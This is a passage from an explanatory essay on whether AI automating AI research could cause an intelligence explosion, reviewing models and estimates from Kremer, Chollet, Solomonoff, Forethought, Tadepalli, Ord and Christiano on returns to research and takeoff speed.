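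With p below 1, growth in technology depends on outside inputs, and the richest countries have indeed grown at a fairly constant rate. American income per person has grown roughly exponentially since 1870, partly because research effort has grown much faster than the population. That cannot continue forever, since the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%.

It is hard to say how strong the loop would be if something restored it. Kremer's estimates give a returns ratio of 2, while Bloom and colleagues' give about 0.3 for the American economy. Most of the gap comes from how they measure research effort. Kremer used population, which he assumed grew at 1% a year, and Bloom and colleagues used research spending, which grew at 4–5% a year after adjusting for wages. If much of that extra spending was necessary, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

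Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can fairly argue that growth became steady only recently, because extra output stopped turning into extra researchers. Growth accelerated while that link held, and AI could restore it because a company can use its revenue to run more AI researchers. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and nobody can be sure the present one is different.

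But growth sped up over thousands of years, and even the late stages took centuries. The population growth rate rose from 0.33% in 1700 to 2% in 1960, slowly enough to give any observer plenty of warning. The end of the acceleration is also fair evidence for the bottleneck view. A curve that had fitted for two thousand years failed within a few decades because it left out how many children people wanted. An accelerating trend in AI could fail in the same way if it depended on an input that people decided not to supply. The speed of the historical loop is a weaker guide to AI, because raising and training a new human researcher takes over twenty years, while copying an AI system takes very little time.

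### Chollet's argument that the loop is already running

The AI researcher François Chollet goes further, arguing that exponentially growing resources in science have produced only linear progress, meaning the same absolute gain in each period. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he wrote that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold in fifty years, yet physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

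Chollet illustrated the idea with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each chooses the most valuable set of discoveries they can make in one career. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. He then imagined an AI that researches AI and builds every discovery into itself. Each discovery makes it faster but is less important than the last by a constant factor, so its progress slows towards zero. If its computing resources grow exponentially at the right rate, its progress is linear.

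The simulation supports less than Chollet took from it. He described the decline in importance as exponential, which would mean losing the same percentage each time, but the contributions fall by 61% and then by only 21%. A field with a fixed stock of discoveries must also run out eventually, whoever is searching, and Chollet acknowledged that an unlimited stock would give a different result. He allowed too that an AI with many big discoveries ahead of it could grow exponentially for a while. That early period might be the one that matters. (He told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".)

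Whether progress is linear or exponential also depends on the unit. If chip density doubles at regular intervals, the number of transistors per chip grows exponentially while the number of doublings grows linearly. Bloom and colleagues count ideas the way one counts doublings, so a constant flow of ideas in their study means steady exponential growth. Chollet's view of science and the record of Moore's law may therefore describe much the same pattern. Some quantities do grow linearly in their natural units. American life expectancy, for example, has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later paper against the singularity hypothesis cites work by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential improvements in hardware gave only linear gains.

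Chollet extended the argument in a 2017 essay claiming that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes much of it. Chollet argued that most systems improve themselves in some sense. Better robots help make better robots, and wealth helps people acquire more wealth. When one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Civilisation is the largest example, because books, computers and scientific institutions help people create better ones. On this view, an intelligence explosion of sorts has been under way for a century or more, and AI will continue it without starting a faster stage.

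Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially, so bottlenecks have not held every such system to linear growth. He broadly agreed that recent science looks linear, but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified AI. He offered little evidence for that explanation. It also fits poorly with the study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity fell in seed breeding, chip companies and most other firms, because many different bureaucracies would have had to get worse at the same time.

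His argument that an old feedback loop can change speed is stronger. According to Kremer, growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, when knowledge had already been building on itself for thousands of years. A nuclear explosion is also a feedback loop, and it is dangerous even though slower loops are common. The last hundred years of steady growth are good evidence that better tools alone do not cause a takeoff, but they cannot rule out a faster stage if the loop itself changes.

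### What changes if AI can replace the researchers

The main reply to these comparisons is that no earlier technology could replace the people who improved it. Better chips help engineers and better corn helps feed them, but neither can do their work. The research organisation Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI could, and that the resulting feedback might overcome the diminishing returns to research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

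The difference weakens only part of the analogy. Ideas get harder to find whether a person or a machine is looking for them, so AIs doing research should run into diminishing returns too. But the slow growth in the number of researchers may not carry over. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. A laboratory whose AI could do the research might do the same much faster, by buying more chips or making its models cheaper to run. In the previous section's terms, history gives some guidance about β, but the steady growth happened when research labour could not multiply in this way.

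Partial replacement does not have the same effect. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. Machines took over that job entirely, but research did not explode, because people still had to decide what to calculate and how to interpret the results. AI that writes most of the code but leaves people to choose the experiments would also be a partial replacement, and the record of chips would be a reasonable guide to it. That record stops being a reasonable guide once AI reaches what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability, when AI working by itself can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that people might keep their research jobs even then, because of regulation or slow adoption, in which case steady growth could continue after its original cause is gone.

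Past that point, the result depends on how AI research compares with the older fields. If its returns ratio were like chips', fully replacing the researchers would lead to rapid acceleration, but if it were like corn's, growth would slow down unless computing power kept increasing. Some other limits would remain even after the researchers were replaced. Yudkowsky himself guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

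## What would turn steady growth into a sudden takeoff?

The case for a sudden takeoff depends on what happens once AI can do all of the research. An early version of the argument was about computer chips.

### Solomonoff's model

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Ord gives this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, as a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff.

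The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also includes money. It assumes that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years. Someone then starts buying machines that can do the same research, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper rises in proportion to the combined number of people and machines. If the first year's budget buys enough machines to match the whole human research community, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. In the 11-year case, Solomonoff expected scientific capacity to grow at least a hundredfold within that time, and compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions in a single year.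 He warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold.

Yudkowsky posted the simple version to a mailing list in 1996, with computer power going to infinity four years after AI researchers matched human ones. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument that computer power would keep doubling. Yudkowsky (1998) called the scenario an illustration of positive feedback that was not plausible in itself, partly because nothing justified assuming the doubling would go on forever.

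Both versions of the model leave out diminishing returns. Including them makes only a modest difference, because the chip industry's record implies a returns ratio of about 5. With that ratio and no duplicated effort, the doublings would take 2 years, 14 months, 8 months and so on, and would all finish within 4.7 years instead of 4. Factories are a bigger problem. As Ord notes, Moore's law has also required growing amounts of capital, and there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

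### Taking people out of software research

New chips take years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can put an improved AI system to work on the next improvement almost immediately, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The modern case for a takeoff therefore rests mainly on software.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out that case in Forethought's March 2025 paper. They define software as everything that improves an AI system apart from the hardware, including the neural network's design, the training methods, the data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools. They define full automation as AI that can do every task in AI research well enough to replace any remote worker on a leading company's research staff. They assume the amount of hardware stays fixed once AI research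 is fully automated, so any lasting acceleration has to come from software.

They illustrate the mechanism with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If each further doubling of efficiency takes 50% more papers than the last, the two researchers write the three papers needed for the next doubling in a month and a half, and progress keeps speeding up until it becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers.

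Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson define the returns to software research as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. This is the returns ratio λ/β, with the same threshold of 1. The measure is useful because researchers can estimate it before full automation, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows.

Suppose the ratio of software growth to research effort growth is 1.4, and human research effort grows by 20% a year. Software then improves steadily by 28% a year. If AI takes over the research while compute stays fixed, research effort grows as fast as the software, at 28%. That pushes software growth towards 39% (1.4 times 28%), which raises the growth of research effort again. With a ratio of 0.7, software growth is also steady before automation, at 14% a year, but afterwards it falls to 10% and then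 7%.

Growth is unlikely to stay exactly exponential by chance. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep it that way by restricting research when progress seems too fast and easing the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed their COVID rules.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

The best data Eth and Davidson found were for image recognition. Epoch AI had estimated that the efficiency of these systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It put the returns ratio at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers in the field to measure research effort. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set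 of logical conditions can all be true at once.

Four of the five figures are above 1, but none is for language models, the kind of AI most likely to automate research. For language models, Eth and Davidson could cite only preliminary work at Epoch AI, which suggested that the ratio was at least as high as for image recognition. They had better evidence on efficiency. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running.

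More recent estimates point the same way. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues' paper is hardly an independent check on the argument, because Eth and Davidson are among its authors. Its other authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows how far the argument has spread among leading researchers.

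### The sudden arrival of millions of researchers

Full automation would also immediately expand the research workforce of leading AI companies far beyond the thousands of people they employ now, whatever the returns ratio. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained the first fully automated researcher could then run many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson thought that a leading company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of its newest model, each producing about ten words a second, rising to many millions of copies within a few years. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems.

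That proviso could fail at first. Recent models do better when they use more computing power to think for longer, and the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But the AI would need less computing power as the software improved, so Eth and Davidson expect this to delay the jump in labour only briefly. They guess that the jump would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two.

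Such a jump could bring very rapid progress even with a ratio below 1. In one of their examples, the ratio is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress keeps slowing, software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year, compared with fourfold in a year if it doubled every six months. With a ratio of 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 81 days.

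The second example is too fast because it ignores duplicated effort. The returns ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on how much the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the AI workforce raised the pace of progress by only 23%, the central assumption in Forethought's later work, each doubling at a ratio of 3 would take 87% as long as the one before, and the whole series would take nearly eight months.

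### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Houlden combine the initial jump and the later acceleration in one simulation. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

Progress would speed up by much less than that. In Davidson and Houlden's simple formula, 30 times as many researchers make software progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share a fixed amount of experiment compute. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication and speeds progress up another 5.5 times, for a combined factor of 15. Estimates from five AI researchers in a survey imply a factor of about 10 when they were asked directly, and 28 when they were asked about each source of speed-up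 separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, because less capable AI would probably have made some of the easier improvements already.

The simulation has four main parameters, and draws a value for each from the ranges in the table.

| Parameter | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns ratio at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
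| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Percentage rise in the pace from 1% more parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Before full automation, software doubles every three months. This is faster than the six months in the earlier paper because Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies, and they think more efficient training improves capability as well as producing savings. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. The program calculates each later doubling time from the returns ratio and the effect of parallel labour. It lowers the returns ratio slightly after each doubling, so that the ratio reaches zero when software can improve no further.

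The authors assume that software and compute have each supplied half of recent AI progress. With compute fixed, three years of ordinary progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. They judge that full automation would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into one year, and that it is unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten. Those figures round the results in the second column below. The third column gives the chances if progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, with the same range of initial speed-ups.

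| Outcome | Full simulation | Initial jump alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

The two columns are almost the same over a full year. The chance of three years' progress in one year is therefore close to the chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold, and it would be about as high if the returns ratio were known to be 1. Self-sustaining acceleration matters for the more abrupt outcomes. It roughly doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and ten years' progress in four months cannot happen without it. Someone could thus accept the 60% figure while doubting that the ratio is above 1, but anyone who doubts that extra labour would speed up research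 very much should reject the figure whatever the ratio.

About three years of progress took AI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three took it to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Another three years' worth of progress, starting from AI that already matched top experts in every part of AI research, would probably lead to systems well beyond human ability in many fields, which would meet most definitions of a sudden takeoff. Davidson and Houlden do not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a completely new approach to AI, because efficiency would have to improve by a further factor of 10^30.

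The probabilities apply only if AI research is fully automated and nobody pauses it for safety checks or legal review. The authors describe the simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, with "massive uncertainties" about the parameters that carry through to the results. They also expect that compute would keep growing in reality, which would make progress faster. In a variant where AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 30%. They think the chance is higher because this variant starts earlier, when more improvements remain to be found, and so uses a higher returns ratio.

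### Did researchers or computers earn the past returns?

All the estimates of the returns ratio come from periods when both compute and the number of researchers were growing. Some of the improvements credited to extra researchers may have come from extra experiments, which a company with fixed compute could not keep adding. Larger computers also let researchers work at new scales, where nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements.

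Eth and Davidson account for this by lowering their estimate of the ratio from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 for research with fixed compute. They do not lower it further, because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Plentiful AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment runs and stop the experiment once the answer is clear. Some kinds of improvement, such as better scaffolding, also need little compute to test.

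The simulation's central value of 1.2 comes from adjusting the image-recognition estimate five times.

| Adjustment | Returns ratio |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
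| Returns fall in the years before full automation | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the initial one only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The adjustment for experiment compute, which lowers the ratio from 4 to 3, looks small. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and compute equal weight in research, so if the two had grown equally fast, labour would deserve half the credit for past progress. The ratio would then fall from 4 to 2, and the final estimate would be about 0.8. They make a smaller cut because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so the number of experiments that size that companies can run has never grown much. Whether the central estimate is above or below 1 depends on this argument, but they offer no direct measurements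 to support it.

They also made an estimate that excluded gains in capability, which are hard to convert into an equivalent number of AI workers. Counting only the efficiency of running AI, they put the ratio between 1 and 2 and concluded that it was still fairly likely to exceed 1. But that estimate omits all three downward adjustments in the table. The same proportional cuts would lower it to roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

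Tadepalli questions whether capability and efficiency can be added together. In this model, software progress accelerates with fixed compute only if both improve fast enough. If AI only comes to need less compute to run, progress is eventually limited by how fast people can do the tasks that AI still cannot do. Learning to do more tasks isn't enough by itself either, because the same compute then has to be spread over all of them. Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns ratio, and both ratios have to be above 1 for software progress to accelerate.

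Using METR's time horizons to measure how quickly AI takes on longer tasks, Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). The estimated efficiency ratio is 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving, on which published estimates differ tenfold. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. These results cover only the work that AI can take over from people. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and if those shortages matter, the 49% should be lower.

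### How far can software improve?

No amount of research will let a pocket calculator think like a scientist, so the returns ratio must eventually fall to zero. Acceleration could end soon after full automation if software were already close to its limits by then, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that. Humans are probably just the first species clever enough to do science, and the wide differences in ability between people suggest that human ability is far below the limit.

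Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for improvement remains by comparing AI with the human brain. They assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations and that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28, so the AI would need 10,000 times as much computation as a person. Because these figures are uncertain, they allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 to 1 million.

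They then ask how much better than a brain a learning system could be. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, counting roughly one a second. By the rules that work best for language models, a system that large should have far more data. A smaller system with more data might reach the same performance with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. People also spend much of their time learning things unrelated to their work, often from poor materials, and evolution had to build the brain out of slow cells that signal mainly to their neighbours. Multiplying seven such factors gives a possible improvement of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the top of the range to 10 in case they have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

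This is the most speculative part of the simulation. Several of the factors are little more than guesses, and their errors multiply. The largest documented improvement that Davidson and Houlden knew of was a hundredfold reduction, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Even the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report for a longer period is less than three orders of magnitude, while the simulation's central case allows for eleven orders of magnitude with fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden mention that two other researchers, Erdil and Barnett, doubt that an acceleration driven by software would last for more than one order of magnitude.

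In the simulation, the limits also affect progress long before software reaches them, because the returns ratio falls steadily along the way. Starting from 1.2, the ratio drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance, or about two orders of magnitude in the central case. After that, progress slows, although it is still much faster than today. The actual decline could be quicker or slower, as the paper acknowledges. If software had only two orders of magnitude left, even the more likely of the paper's two main outcomes would be impossible, because three years of recent progress amounts to roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

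### Waiting for new models to train

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If software doubled every 11 days, as in the simulation's central case, eight doublings would happen during one training run. Any improvement that required a new model would have to wait for the run to finish, and the AI systems doing the research would stay the same in the meantime.

Companies could get around long training times by relying on improvements that do not need a new model, such as better scaffolding or short periods of extra training. They could also use some of the efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, Eth and Davidson suggest, a company could make its next run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Companies choose the length of a training run partly by weighing speed against cost, and they would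 have good reason to choose shorter runs if models went out of date within weeks. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining time in another version of their simulation. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training runs have to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. In their central accelerating case, software efficiency already has to double about five times for the pace to double once, and retraining raises that number to six. The chance of making three years of progress in one year stays at 57%.

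This test assumes that training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, which is the point in dispute. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far the workarounds can go. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum. Acceleration might then stop, but progress could continue at the pace it had reached.

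## Can progress speed up a great deal without a sudden takeoff?

If training runs cannot get shorter than some minimum, AI improving AI could accelerate progress for a while before it settled back into exponential growth at a faster rate. Neither the bottleneck view nor the takeoff view quite describes this. Whether it amounted to a sudden takeoff would depend on how fast the new rate was.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

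In the usual formula, dA/dt = kA^p, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that other formulas behave differently. Let f(A) be the speed of progress when capability is at level A. To find out how long A takes to reach infinity, divide the climb into tiny steps, work out how long each step takes at the speed for that level, and add up the times:

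t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite. For f(A) = A log(A), the steps get quicker as A rises, but not by enough to make the total finite. A grows as a double exponential, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. With the slightly stronger feedback f(A) = A log(A)², the total is finite. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, A reaches infinity in about 17 months.

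Rising growth rates alone do not produce a singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year but would never become infinite.

Ord suggests how A log(A) might arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and having more of them makes each one slightly more productive because they pick up ideas from one another. If each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of A, total progress is proportional to A log(A). The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this formula to those with a singularity, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But a little duplicated effort, or a little more difficulty in finding ideas, would be enough to stop progress from following the formula. If improvement were continuous, Ord would have treated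 this case as a footnote.

### Improvement in rounds

AI improves in steps, because people or AI systems have to finish building a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the noise grows in steps of that length, too short for most people to notice. The steps in AI research can last months.

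With a fixed generation time, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, dA/dt = A² takes A from 1 to infinity in one year if improvement is continuous. If the same gain of A² arrives once a year instead, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years, but it is finite at every date. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum above zero.

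Growth becomes singular only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. They do in Solomonoff's model, where each round takes half as long as the last. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time has no limit. The first thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and the first million take about fourteen.

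Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the improvement made in it. Then:

A is singular if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

In words, all the rounds together must take a finite time, and the improvements must add up to more than any limit. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for his paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary, because improvement stays limited if there is time for only a few rounds or if the improvements add up to a fixed total. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar threshold for computers that design their successors. Growth is singular if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

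Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the division is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes very slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds just 1/n to A. Growth is singular only in the second loop, even though its gains are far smaller.

The example also shows that whether growth is singular has little to do with what people would experience. If A starts at 1 in both cases, the loop with enormous gains takes it to a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The singular loop takes A to about 3 in the same time and to only about 70 after fifty years, though A becomes infinite after about a hundred years. Showing that AI progress cannot be singular would therefore rule out very little of what people worry about. Ord considers growth that is faster than exponential but not singular to be the default when improvement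 comes in rounds, and such growth includes some very sudden takeoffs.

Falling doubling times can be misleading for the same reason. In the example where A reaches 3.3 million, the fifth year alone multiplies it about 1,800-fold, equivalent to doubling every five weeks, but each round of the loop still takes a year. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later reinforcement learning.

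### Settling at a faster pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can improve AI through several loops, some much slower than others. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If the underlying model stayed the same, the gains from rewriting the scaffolding would probably soon run out.

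Suppose that when people do the research, each round takes six months and doubles A. Once AI begins to take over the research, each round takes 20% less time than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of about a month. The figures are invented, but Ord describes these stages.

| Stage | What sets the pace | Shape of growth | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | Human researchers | Exponential | A doubles every 6 months |
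| Speeding up | Rounds getting shorter | Faster than exponential | 8 doublings in 20 months |
| Machine speed | The shortest possible round | A faster exponential | A doubles every month |
| Levelling off | Running out of improvements | Slower and slower | A approaches a maximum |

If the rounds had no minimum length, A would become infinite 24 months after they began to shorten. The record would fit that forecast perfectly for the first 20 months, until the rounds stopped getting shorter. By month 24, A would be about 4,000 times its starting level. Six-month rounds would have raised it only 16-fold, so progress would have sped up a great deal even though the forecast was wrong.

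Progress would look like a smooth exponential whether research ran at human speed or at machine speed. A few years of steady growth could therefore come from a research loop that AI has barely entered or from one that it already runs as fast as possible. An observer would need to know who was doing the research, or have records from before the acceleration, to tell the two apart.

The steady growth at machine speed depends on each round improving A by the same percentage. Ord finds this assumption plausible but does not test it. If ideas get harder to find, each round might achieve less than the last, and growth would slow. If more capable AI makes bigger discoveries, growth could keep accelerating even after the rounds stop getting shorter.

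In Jones's equation, growing inputs steady the growth rate, but at machine speed they might not have enough time to have this effect. Even if the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it grows only about 10% between monthly rounds, so a laboratory doubling A every month would be working with nearly fixed hardware. The coincidence objection therefore has some force at this stage. A long, perfectly steady exponential at machine speed seems less likely than a fast stretch in which the growth rate drifts up or down.

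The levelling off could come early or late. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best any neural network could do with a given amount of compute, and a lack of training data about things people rarely write down. Progress could also stall because a system becomes too large and complicated to improve, long before it is close to optimal. On Ord's account, an intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, whereas some discussions assume it would end only at those limits, with something close to a perfect reasoner.

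### Size and abruptness

Progress could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve never changed. Let A(t) be the path progress would take with human researchers alone. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, the path would be A(10t), and each year would bring a decade of progress. If A had been doubling every year, it would grow about a thousandfold every year, but the growth would still be exponential.

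Ord worries about this for several reasons. Safety research might not speed up as much as capabilities research, and governments would have no more time to react than before. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as two and a half years brought at the old pace, which could let the leader win outright. Even so, Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that he thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

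The size of a speed-up is separate from how abruptly it arrives. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes the two by looking at the transition from human-driven to AI-driven research. The transition begins when 1% more AI workers would speed up progress a tenth as much as 1% more people would, and ends when they would speed it up nine-tenths as much. These cut-offs are admittedly arbitrary. The transition could take anywhere from months to decades, and progress could end up twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

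The table shows how the two differ, assuming that the pace rises by a constant percentage throughout the transition.

| Final speed-up | Length of transition | Rise in the pace | Progress during the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 6% a month | 1.4 years' worth |
| 2 times | 10 years | 7% a year | 14 years' worth |
| 10 times | 1 year | 21% a month | 3.9 years' worth |
| 10 times | 10 years | 26% a year | 39 years' worth |

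Someone who holds the bottleneck view could accept even an abrupt change, such as a doubling of the pace within a year, as a one-off gain from better tools. A tenfold speed-up over ten years would be gradual and give people plenty of warning, but it could still lead to a sudden takeoff. If AI reached roughly human level only at the end of those ten years, the following year would bring as much progress as a decade at the original pace.

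Forethought expects the most abrupt transition, and the largest speed-up, in software. Software research happens entirely on computers, its tasks are less varied than those of chip-making, and much of the data for learning them is online or in the heads of AI companies' own staff. Training a new model also takes less time than producing new chips or building chip factories.

Estimates of the initial speed-up in software range from 2 to 20 times, which Forethought describes as very speculative. For hardware, it cites interviews in which people thought that an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as a human one might make progress two to four times as fast over the next year. The much smaller gain in progress suggests that even people who expect AI to be very useful expect something else to limit progress. A perfect design for a GPU, the kind of chip most used to train AI, might make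 hardware progress 4 to 14 times as fast if the gains arrived over two years. These are guesses from a rough research note. The loops could also affect one another, since AI might take over chip design very suddenly if software improved quickly enough.

### Why a "slow takeoff" is still fast

Christiano's slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, is the best-known view between steady growth and an overnight jump. His full definition, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, also requires output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two, and so on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate or even fast by Bostrom's standards.

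Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires growth rates to rise, and his blog post *Hyperbolic growth* explains why he expected them to. By the estimates he used, world output took 1,000 years to double after AD 1, then 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and 15 years by 1975. Growth then slowed, but he thought it more likely than not that the older pattern would eventually return. He sketched a future in which successive doublings took 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years, and said he had little idea whether this would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. If doubling times kept halving, output would become infinite in a finite time. He admitted that the extrapolation was speculative, but thought it less so than projecting forty years of slowing growth indefinitely.

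A commenter objected that the slowdown was new. World output had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5% a year, whereas throughout earlier history three doublings had normally brought faster growth. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy normally accelerates, but it is less relevant to the argument about AI, which depends on machines supplying the extra workers that people no longer supply.

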